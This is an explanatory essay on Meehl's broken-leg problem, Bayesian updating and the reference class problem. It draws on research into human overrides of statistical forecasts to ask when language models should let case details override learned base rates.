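# When an AI model should let the details of a case override a strong base rate

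## The broken-leg problem and the terms it needs

The broken-leg problem is the question of when to set aside a well-tested statistical prediction because of a single fact about the case at hand. The American psychologist Paul Meehl posed it in the 1950s, when psychologists were arguing over whether a formula or an experienced clinician makes better predictions about people. The same question arises for AI language models. Training on very large amounts of text gives a model strong expectations about what is usual, but users bring it particular cases, a few of which are very unusual.

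### Professor X and veteran Jones

Meehl states the problem most fully in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist wants to predict whether Professor X will go to the cinema tonight, and has an equation that gives a probability of 0.90. If the family doctor then reports that Professor X has just broken a leg, no sensible sociologist would stay with 0.90.

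The equation has no term for broken legs because none of the sociologist's 750 cases, 500 for fitting and 250 for validation, involved one. A fitting procedure can find a weight only for something that varies in the data. A bigger sample would eventually include a few broken legs, but it would still miss other rare events that keep a person at home, such as a burst pipe or a telephone call from a sick aunt, because the list of such events is endless.

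The sociologist may still take the broken leg into account, because knowledge of what a broken leg does comes from outside the sample. A broken leg is one of many injuries that stop people getting about, and going to the cinema is one of many activities that require getting about. People have seen how such injuries affect such activities in vastly more than 750 cases. So a sociologist who sets the equation aside is still relying on past frequencies, but from a much larger and older set of cases.

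Meehl lists four features that make a broken leg safe to use. It is an objective fact that anyone can check with high accuracy. Its effect is close to perfect, and practically everybody agrees on this, whatever their school of thought. It does not interact with the other variables. A broken leg keeps a keen filmgoer at home as surely as an indifferent one, so nobody has to work out how it combines with age or temperament. Finally, predicting from it requires no doubtful theory.

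Meehl contrasts this with the case of a veteran called Jones, who has a 0.75 chance of responding to therapy according to an equation. Suppose a clinician wants to disregard that figure because Jones has a "mother problem". Like the fact in the doctor's report, the mother problem was left out of the equation, but it has none of the four features. Whether Jones has one is a matter of interpretation, on which two competent clinicians may differ. Nobody has shown that patients with mother problems nearly always fail in therapy. If the problem does matter, its effect probably depends on what else is true of Jones and on who treats him. The inference also depends on a theory of personality that many psychologists reject.

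Given this contrast, Meehl answers his title question by saying that people will have to use their heads most of the time, because most questions have no formula. When a formula exists and the clinician disagrees with it, he would side with the clinician if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". This strictness makes more sense given that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to do it too often. A fact with only two or three of the four features can still be informative, and the arithmetic below allows for that. Meehl's list works better as a description of the cases in which nobody needs to do the arithmetic.

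The 1957 article took up an example from Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025) retells the earlier version in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted in the book that clinicians may be good at noticing such oddities, but he said somebody must then count how often they are right, and the book closes with the phrase "always the actuary will have the final word". A clinician who announces that this case is different has made a prediction like any other, and if such announcements have a worse record than the table, it is sensible to ignore them.

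Meehl was writing against a more radical position. As Recht recounts, the psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that a group's rate gives no information about any individual in it. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. On that view every case is a broken-leg case, and a base rate should never guide a judgement about an individual. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied in 1952 that if each patient is unique, the clinician's experience is as useless as the statistician's table, because it too comes from other patients. Hill's reply also applies to the broken leg, since the doctor knows what this fracture will do because of what other fractures have done. Meehl ended up nearer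 to Hill, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, judged that nobody had significantly improved on his defence of applying group frequencies to individuals in the half-century since.

### Definitions, and Bayes' rule in odds form

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a stated class of cases, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. Statisticians call that class the *reference class*. For Professor X, the base rate is 0.90, and the reference class is the set of past cases similar to his on the variables in the equation.

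A *case detail* is a fact about the case that the base rate does not already reflect. For example, if the equation includes the professor's age, then his being seventy is not a case detail, and a forecaster who lowers the prediction because of it has counted his age twice. To *override* a base rate is to answer or act against what it alone would support. A *broken-leg case* is one in which a rare, checkable and nearly decisive detail makes the usual prediction wrong.

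Bayes' rule determines how far a detail should move a prediction. Its most convenient form here uses odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Let E stand for the exception, in this case that Professor X stays at home, and D for the detail, the broken leg. The ordinary form of the rule gives the probability of E given D as P(D | E) × P(E) / P(D), and the probability of "not E" given D in the same way. Dividing one by the other cancels P(D) and leaves:

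P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)]

The odds after learning the detail equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the detail is if the exception is real than if it is not.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how the rule works. The equation gives Professor X a 0.10 chance of staying in, so the prior odds of the exception are 1 to 9. Suppose he has a broken leg on one in 200 of the evenings he spends at home and one in 200,000 of the evenings he spends at the cinema. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1,000 to 9 that he stays at home, a probability of 1,000/1,009, or about 0.99. His chance of going to the cinema therefore drops from 90% to just under 1%.

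On these numbers he has a broken leg about one evening in 2,000, and a sociologist who collected 750 cases like his would have roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no broken legs. A nearly decisive detail can therefore be absent from a reasonably large sample. Its rarity does not weaken it as evidence, because the rule depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not their size.

The same calculation gives a very different result for Jones, whose prior odds of failing to respond are 1 to 3. Suppose clinicians find a mother problem in 40% of the patients who fail to respond and in 30% of those who respond. The likelihood ratio is then 4/3, so the odds of failure rise to 4 to 9 and his chance of responding falls from 0.75 to 0.69. A forecaster who ignored the detail would lose a little accuracy, but it is far from enough to reverse the prediction.

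The term "likelihood" is easy to misread. It refers to how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* calls it an unfortunate but now unavoidable choice of terminology. In the example, only one home evening in 200 comes with a broken leg, while about 99% of broken-leg evenings are home evenings. Someone who confuses the two figures will either dismiss a strong detail because it seldom accompanies the exception, or accept a weak one because it often does. The calculation also assumes that the leg is broken, but the sociologist has only a report of a fracture, and the answer depends on how reliable that report is.

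*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a forecaster gives 0.90 on a hundred evenings, the professor should go out on about ninety of them. Good calibration overall is compatible with large errors in rare cases, and a derivation in Recht helps to explain why. Take a group of cases that look identical in the recorded data, in which the outcome occurs with frequency q, and give all of them the same probability p. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if not), the average penalty is:

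q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = q, so the best possible prediction for a group is its own rate, and no clinician working from the same data can beat a table with the correct rates. The clinician can do better in the broken-leg case only because he knows a fact that the table doesn't include. That fact splits the group in two, and the smaller group, evenings with a broken leg, has its own rate of about 0.01.

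With the numbers above, staying at 0.90 on a broken-leg evening adds about 0.8 to the Brier score for that evening. Averaged over the 2,000 evenings that include one broken leg, that is 0.0004 per evening, compared with the equation's usual average penalty of 0.09. An evaluator who looked only at the average would hardly notice whether a forecaster could handle broken legs. Recht considers Meehl's contest "rigged" in roughly this sense, because a statistical rule has to win once everybody agrees to judge by averages, even though the person affected by a decision cares about one case. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't entitle the clinician to override the equation at will. Somebody still has to find out whether the claimed exceptions are real by scoring them separately as a group.

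### One system in both roles

In Meehl's examples the formula and the clinician are separate. The equation yields 0.90, the doctor telephones, the sociologist changes the figure, and anyone can compare the two numbers afterwards. A language model does both jobs in one computation. Its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) hold a *learned base rate*, the expectation a model has absorbed from training about what is usual, whether or not it can state that expectation as a number. The weights also hold the general knowledge that broken legs keep people at home. The case detail, that this professor broke his leg this afternoon, can come only from the input, as a sentence in the user's message or a line in a retrieved document. The model then produces an answer, usually without recording what it would have predicted if the detail had been absent.

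Coin flips are a clean test of a learned base rate because the correct answer is known exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave a range of small open models 50 differently worded prompts about a flipped coin and measured the probability each model assigned to "heads". Every model was biased towards heads. The researchers then added a sentence stating what percentage of the time the coin lands on heads. This mostly had little effect on models without instruction training, which still assigned heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0 or 100%.

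Listing actual flips in the prompt worked better than describing the coin. As few as three flips improved the predictions markedly, though even a hundred did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from a poor starting point. The models were small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how current systems behave. Stating the coin's bias is also closer to correcting a base rate than to reporting a broken leg. Still, the experiment shows that a model can keep relying on a learned base rate after a plain sentence contradicts it, whereas any sensible sociologist would drop the 0.90 for Professor X on learning of his broken leg.

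There is some evidence about how a model balances the two internally. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the crudest learned base rate of all, the frequency of each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of one) in the training text. In the four model families they examined, a single direction in the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into word probabilities encodes these frequencies. The strength of the state along that direction, which they write as λ, acts as an exponent. For two candidate words a and b, their formula implies:

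P(a | context) / P(b | context) = [frequency of a / frequency of b]^λ × [L(a) / L(b)]

Here L is the contribution of everything else in the model's state. The formula is Bayes' rule in odds form with an adjustable weight, λ, on the prior. If a is a hundred times as common as b, the prior favours a by 100 to 1 when λ is 1, by 10 to 1 when λ is 0.5, and not at all when λ is 0.

Liu and colleagues found that λ falls as the context becomes more informative, meaning that the models then rely less on word frequency. This is roughly what one would want. For example, λ is lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the", although the two prompts are about equally long. When they shuffled the words of a passage, λ stayed high throughout, and when they spliced two unrelated articles together, it jumped at the join and then fell again. The result does not extend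 to Professor X, because word frequency is very different from an expectation about what professors do on Fridays. An expectation of that kind would be part of L, mixed up with the effect of the case detail.

When the model's stored knowledge and its input give different answers, Bayes' rule applies to the choice between them. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, write it with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

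log odds that the input is right and the model wrong = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior is how often, in a given deployment, the input is right when it conflicts with the model's own answer. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the other evidence is if one of them is right than if the other is. Suppose that, when they conflict, retrieved documents are right three times for every time the model is right, and some feature of the present document is six times as probable if the model is right. The odds that the document is right are then 3 × 1/6, or 1 to 2, so the model should keep its own answer. Pham Van and Tran recall a case from May 2024 in which that would have been better, when a search engine repeated a joke from a forum thread and advised users to put glue in pizza sauce.

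A large change in a model's prediction does not by itself show that the input behind it is important, because a broken leg and a forum joke can change the prediction equally. AdaCAD, a method for adjusting a model's output, nevertheless moves the answer towards a document in proportion to how far the document shifts the model's prediction. Pham Van and Tran tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with documents altered to contain a wrong answer. The average adjustment was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, it gave a wrong answer 20% of the time when it read the altered document without AdaCAD and 70% of the time with it.

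The doctor in Meehl's story supplies some of what is missing, since a family doctor is in a position to know. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tests whether language models give weight to that kind of standing. Its prompts contradict what the model has stored, for instance by saying that a thing is purple when the stored answer is green, and they vary in how authoritative they sound. The model's response changes with the framing. That is reasonable when the authority is genuine, but anyone can write "the family doctor reports" in a prompt.

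## What happened when people were allowed to override the formula

Meehl advised overruling a formula "very, very seldom", partly because of how he thought people behave when the choice is theirs. Researchers can test this by showing people the formula's answer, letting them depart from it, and comparing their results with the formula's. Psychologists began doing this with clinicians in the 1960s. More recent studies follow judges and sales planners who overrule formulas as part of their jobs.

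### Clinicians who had seen the answer

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared a rule with human judges on a routine task for clinicians, deciding whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic from scores on a long questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The rule adds three of the scores, subtracts two others and compares the total with a cut-off. On 861 patients' profiles, the rule was right 70% of the time and the best of 29 judges was right 67% of the time. When Goldberg let judges see the rule's result before they decided, they would still have done better by always following it.

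Leli and Filskov found a bigger gap in 1984, when clinicians used intelligence test results to detect brain damage. The rule was right in 83% of cases, while two groups of clinicians who had seen its answer were right in 68% and 75%.

People who have some ability to spot a rule's errors can still do worse than the rule when they override it. With only two possible diagnoses, an override is right exactly when the rule is wrong. Leli and Filskov's rule would misdiagnose 17 patients in 100. Suppose a clinician reverses 20 of its 100 diagnoses, and 6 of those reversals are right. The reversals correct 6 errors and add 14, so the number of correct diagnoses falls from 83 to 75. The clinician is right in 30% of the reversals, while random reversals would be right only 17% of the time. But reversals raise the score only if more than half of them are right.

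Dawes, Faust and Meehl discussed both studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They suggested that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might do better than the formula alone, but added that nobody had tested this adequately. Whether it works depends on whether clinicians can tell their good overrides from their bad ones. If the clinician above made only the five reversals that felt surest, and four were right, the score would be 86, which beats the rule. If sureness didn't predict accuracy, about 30% would be right, as before, and the score would be about 81. Overriding less often helps in both cases, but in the second the best policy is never to override.

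Most of the research on Meehl's question compares the clinician with the formula instead of letting one correct the other. Two meta-analyses pool the results of these studies. As Recht summarises them, Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 comparisons. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of these, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in about 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) collected 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were roughly equal and 10% favoured the clinician. On average the statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

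These results don't show how well people handle broken-leg cases. Goldberg's judges saw only the questionnaire profile, which the rule also used, and Meehl's comparison gives the person and the formula the same information. People who override the formula in such a study can only be giving different weights to facts it already includes. To find out whether people recognise real exceptions, researchers have to study people who have information that the formula doesn't use.

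### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends release or detention. The judge reads the recommendation in a report that also contains facts the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address, or an officer's note that the defendant may be a threat to a witness.

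The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all cases.

These overrides are harder to score than a diagnosis because a judge may overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more people than its designers wanted to, not because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct would have followed if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does will match that figure, however lenient she is.

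Nobody can observe the algorithm's misconduct rate directly, because judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants it would have released, and those defendants had no chance to miss a court date. The researchers get round this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges at random, so different judges see similar mixes of people. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results come close to showing what the whole low-scoring group would do. For each score cut-off, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge releases from the group against the share of the group that judge releases, fit a straight line, and read off its value at 100%. Combining the results for many cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they need.

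On this measure, the judges' discretion added 2.4 percentage points of misconduct, about 15% of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, this means the detained defendants were less risky than the released ones. But the gap is barely larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, so the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure.

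Judges who did well in their earlier cases also tended to do well in later ones. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between performance in the two halves was 0.64 after allowing for chance. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between judges who were good at overriding the formula and those who were bad at it.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges were in the better group. The only predictor was a past career in the police, which lowered a judge's chance of being in that group by about 25 percentage points.

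The better and worse judges differed in how they used facts outside the algorithm. The researchers trained a new model to imitate the judges' release decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that the other facts they responded to were informative. The worse judges underperformed it, so their extra information made their decisions worse. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to an officer's note of an aggravating factor, which predicts a good deal. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and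 the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

This account of the better judges is less certain than the overall result. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers put a judge in the "high-skill" group if there was more than a 10% chance that the judge beat the algorithm, so the group must include some who did not. In a *Man and Machine* review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the evidence suggestive and point out that 62 judges is a small sample.

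Their review also includes results more favourable to judges. In the first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed that trial and found that the tool alone misclassified more defendants than the judges did, mostly because its recommendations were too harsh. The value of an override depends on the quality of the formula as well as the person, and the 90% figure comes from one city and one algorithm.

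The bail study only partly supports the suggestion of Dawes, Faust and Meehl. Most of these judges would have come closer to the algorithm's results by overriding it less. A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which Angelova and colleagues cite, similarly found that managers who overrode a hiring test more often ended up with worse employees. But the good and bad judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were good.

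### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods offer much more data. Software forecasts next month's sales of each product from past sales, and planners then adjust the forecasts for things the software leaves out. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, applies Meehl's example to this work, where the broken leg might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion that the model does not already include.

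Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, together with the sales that followed. In three of the companies, people's adjustments to the statistical forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

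*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article for practitioners about the same companies, reports the size of these effects. In the three manufacturing companies, adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Allowing only downward adjustments would have cut it by over 20 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing.

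The researchers have a plausible explanation for the effect of size. Senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable news of an important event. Planners often make small adjustments to hedge against doubtful information, or to show that someone has looked at the forecast. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the early forecasts than the later ones, because they got tired.

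*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that planners at the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. Promotions and shortages can't be common enough to explain that many adjustments. The paper also reviews laboratory experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept doing this even when a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Other experiments found that adjusting for a known event, such as a promotion, usually helps if the information is reliable and random variation does not hide the event's effect.

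The field data cannot show directly that the large adjustments worked because they reflected known events. Testing this would require a record of the reason for each adjustment, and Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the companies kept such records effectively. A later analysis makes their explanation look less secure. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Large downward adjustments still did well, but there was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Adjusting for a reliable report of a coming event is still a good idea, but planners make many adjustments without such a report, and the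 size of an adjustment does not prove that the planner had a good reason for it.

### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht thinks the terms of this contest largely decided its result in advance. Under Meehl's terms, there are only a few possible outcomes, both sides have the same recorded data, and the winner is whoever has the better average score. As explained earlier, the best prediction under the Brier score for a group of cases with identical recorded data is the group's own rate. Recht extends this to any fixed penalty, under which the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in the group. He concludes that a statistical rule must be the best predictor "almost by definition". He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

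The mathematics is correct, but it proves only that some statistical rule is unbeatable, namely the one with the correct rate for every group. Goldberg's sum of five scores had no such guarantee. A real formula has to estimate its rates from past cases, and those rates can change. Recht says that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The clinicians in the meta-analyses could therefore have beaten the formulas, and occasionally they did.

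The argument applies even less to bail judges and sales planners, because they had information the formula lacked and could have beaten it even when scored by averages. A minority of the judges probably did. The other judges had the same sort of report but made worse decisions than the algorithm, and no choice of scoring rule made that inevitable.

Recht's other complaint is that averages omit benefits that matter to the person affected by a decision. Angelova and colleagues tested part of this in the bail study. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. They also found that judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to do better on racial fairness, measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These checks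 cannot cover values that nobody recorded, such as a benefit that only the defendant and his family would notice.

At the fourth company in the sales study, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. When Fildes and Goodwin talked to the planners, they learned that the planners were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than predicting sales. That amount is deliberately higher than the most likely level of sales, so the error was a poor measure of their judgement. The planners had caused some of the confusion by calling both quantities "forecasts".

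Overrides should still be scored in such cases, but only after deciding what they are supposed to achieve. Meehl's test counts how often a clinician's claimed exceptions prove right. Its appeal is that nobody has to decide beforehand whether intuition works, since a clinician with a real gift for noticing exceptions would pass.

The test needs a lot of data. Judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases each, or roughly 110 overrides at an override rate of 18%. Even so, Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well individual judges perform. A clinician who claims an exception a few times a year would not accumulate enough cases in a career to show whether those exceptions should be trusted.

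### What carries over to AI models

The arithmetic of overrides is the same for a language model as for a person. If there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, departing from a base rate helps only if the model is right more than half the time when it departs. A model can be better than chance at spotting exceptions and still fall short of that. A low override rate doesn't show that a model has good judgement either, because the good and bad judges in the bail study had similar rates.

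A convincing explanation is weak evidence for an override. Fildes and Goodwin recount how, in December 2003, the Bloomberg news channel attributed a rise in the price of US government bonds to the capture of Saddam Hussein, and half an hour later attributed a fall to the same event. Sales planners could explain nearly every movement in a graph, including the random ones. Language models are at least as fluent, so a model's ability to give a reason for treating a case as exceptional is weak evidence that the case is exceptional.

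The causes of human error carry over less well to models. A model does not tire towards the end of a meeting or need to show a manager that it has done some work. It also lacks the fear of being conspicuously wrong that made planners' large adjustments a sign of good information, so the size of a model's departure from the usual answer is no reason to trust it.

The researchers could score judges and planners because the formula's answer was on file before anyone changed it. With a language model, somebody usually has to create that record by asking the same question without the unusual detail. They can then run the model on thousands of test cases and measure its overrides far more precisely than a single judge's. That precision also matters more for a model, because a widely used model repeats the same tendencies with all its users, while a court with 62 judges has a mixture of good and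 bad overriders.

Of the lessons from this research, the advice to override less often applies least well to AI models. Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave it to clinicians, who were finding too many exceptions to the formula. A model that still favours heads after reading that a coin is biased towards tails has the opposite fault, and telling it to override less often would make that fault worse.

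## Choosing the right base rate

Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another, so there is usually more than one base rate to choose from. Whether a model overrides too often or too seldom depends on which base rate is used. The first step in deciding whether to override is therefore to identify the outcome and class that the base rate describes.

### One case, several classes

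Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, asked 117 people to estimate the chance that a doctoral student of sociology at the Hebrew University was male. They learned that 80% of the doctoral students in the School of Social Sciences were male, and that 70% of the students in its sociology department were female. The most common answers were 80% and 30%, and the median was 55%.

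All of these answers are defensible, because the two rates do not determine the rate for doctoral students of sociology. If the school has 100 doctoral students and ten of them are sociologists, those ten could be all men or all women, and both percentages would still hold.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be doctoral students of sociology, if there is enough data on them. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer people, so its rate is less certain. A rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points if it comes from ten students and 1.4 points if it comes from a thousand. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't determine which class to use when the only available classes partly overlap, as doctoral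 students and sociologists do.

Narrowing a reference class until it contains only the case at hand leaves no base rate to predict from, because the outcome of its one member isn't known yet. *The Specific Evidence Rule* makes a related argument, that shrinking a reference class to a single member removes the generality that made it useful.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise for the main accounts of probability, although many philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as frequency. For example, someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can believe to degree 0.55 that the student is male, but must still decide which facts about the student should determine that number. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar reply to a proposal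 that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. The doctor must still choose which considerations to take into account.

A language model's learned base rate resembles a degree of belief, and Hájek's argument applies to it too. Training produced this rate from a huge mixture of texts, and nobody chose the class it describes.

### The same evidence in two places

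The choice of reference class can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose a patient has a sign that is 200 times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. In the general population, 1 person in 100,000 has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 200 gives odds of 200 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.2%. In a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 500 has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 499, and the same sign gives odds of 200 to 499, a probability of about 29%.

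The clinic's doctors give the sign the same weight as everyone else does, but they start from the base rate for a different reference class. Someone who knew only the population rate might think they were overriding it on thin evidence. An apparent override may therefore reflect only a different choice of reference class.

Attending the clinic is itself evidence, and it multiplies the odds by about 200 compared with the general population, as much as the sign does. A forecaster can treat attendance as part of the reference class or as a case detail and get 29% either way, provided that it counts only once. A forecaster can easily count the sign twice, though. If family doctors refer people to the clinic because they have this sign, then every patient there has it, and the clinic's rate of 1 in 500 already takes it into account. The right answer is then 0.2%, and a doctor who multiplies the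 odds by 200 again will overestimate the probability by a factor of more than 100.

The likelihood ratio may also change with the class. People without the disease in the general population are mostly healthy, while those in the clinic often have another illness that could produce the same sign. The sign would then be less than 200 times as probable in clinic patients with the disease as in those without it, and 29% would be too high. A model that combines a base rate from one population with a likelihood ratio from another can get a bad answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

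### The taxicab problem

People do not choose base rates by looking for the narrowest reliable class. The best-known evidence is a puzzle that Bar-Hillel took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that in such light the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Green?

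In 100 such accidents, with cabs in the same proportions as in the city, 15 involve Green cabs, and the witness calls 12 of them Green. The other 85 involve Blue cabs, and the witness mistakenly calls 17 of those Green. So of the 29 cabs called Green, 12 (41%) are Green. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 15 to 85 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 are 12 to 17.

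Bar-Hillel gave this problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80%, which was the witness's accuracy, and only about a tenth of them gave an answer close to 41%. Changing the order of the information, the proportions of cabs and the reliability of the witness made little difference. Yet people readily use a base rate when they have no other information. Bar-Hillel concluded that people ignore the proportions of cabs because those proportions seem irrelevant once there is a witness.

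She then tried to make the base rate seem relevant. In a new story, a pumping station has two motors. Motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a testing device that is right 80% of the time identifies B as the cause. The arithmetic is the same as in the cab problem, but the median estimate of the chance that B was at fault, among 39 people, was 40%, close to the correct 41%. The 85% now seemed to reflect motor A's worse condition, rather than just how common something was, as it had with the cabs.

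Four other stories with the same structure gave median answers of 38%, 60%, 68% and 75%, so a causal base rate affects people's answers but does not reliably make them correct. *Causal Models can be Used to Predict Base-Rate Neglect* (Sloman, 2003) later used the causal explanation to predict how individuals would answer the cab problem.

Preferring causal rates is reasonable because a rate that reflects a lasting cause is more likely to hold in the next case than one that reflects a coincidence. But the preference leads people to the wrong answer in the cab problem, where the number of cabs of each color matters even though being common does not make a Blue cab drive badly.

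A better reason to question the 85% is that it describes the whole city. Bar-Hillel notes that someone who knew the proportion of Blue cabs in the quarter where the accident happened could reasonably use that instead, but should not discard the city's rate if the local one is only an estimate. Suppose an observer counts 20 cabs in that quarter and ten are Green. With the local rate alone, the probability that the witness is right rises from 41% to 80%. A compromise is to count the city's rate as another 20 cabs, three of them Green. The pooled rate is then 13 Green cabs in 40, and the probability is about 66%. Giving the city's rate the weight of 20 cabs is a judgement about how much quarters of the city differ, and a forecaster who had counted 2,000 local cabs could largely ignore the city's rate.

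### How a learned base rate can be the wrong one

A base rate that a model has learned doesn't come with a label for the class of cases it describes, as a rate in a table does, and there are several reasons to expect it to describe the wrong class.

People write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. Plane crashes get far more coverage than safe landings, and doctors publish reports of rare diseases more readily than of common colds. A model that learned how often events happen from how often people describe them would overestimate how common crashes and rare diseases are. Training text also includes crash statistics, which may correct this bias, but nobody should assume that a model's estimates match real frequencies. Developers can worsen the bias if exceptions are more common in their later training examples than in the world.

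The right reference class for a deployed model is the people who send it a given kind of question, and its training text may contain few of them. These people are not a random sample of the population. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous has often noticed it changing, so dangerous moles are more common among people who ask than in the population. Worry also leads people with ordinary headaches to ask about brain tumours, so tumours may be far rarer among people who ask than among the patients in medical case reports.

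The world also changes after training ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to name the latest holder of a title or host of an event. On 4% of prompts, models without instruction training gave the answer that was current when their training data ended. On 81%, they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, such as naming Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so less has been written about recent events. Models with instruction training declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and their other answers were closer to the training cutoff.

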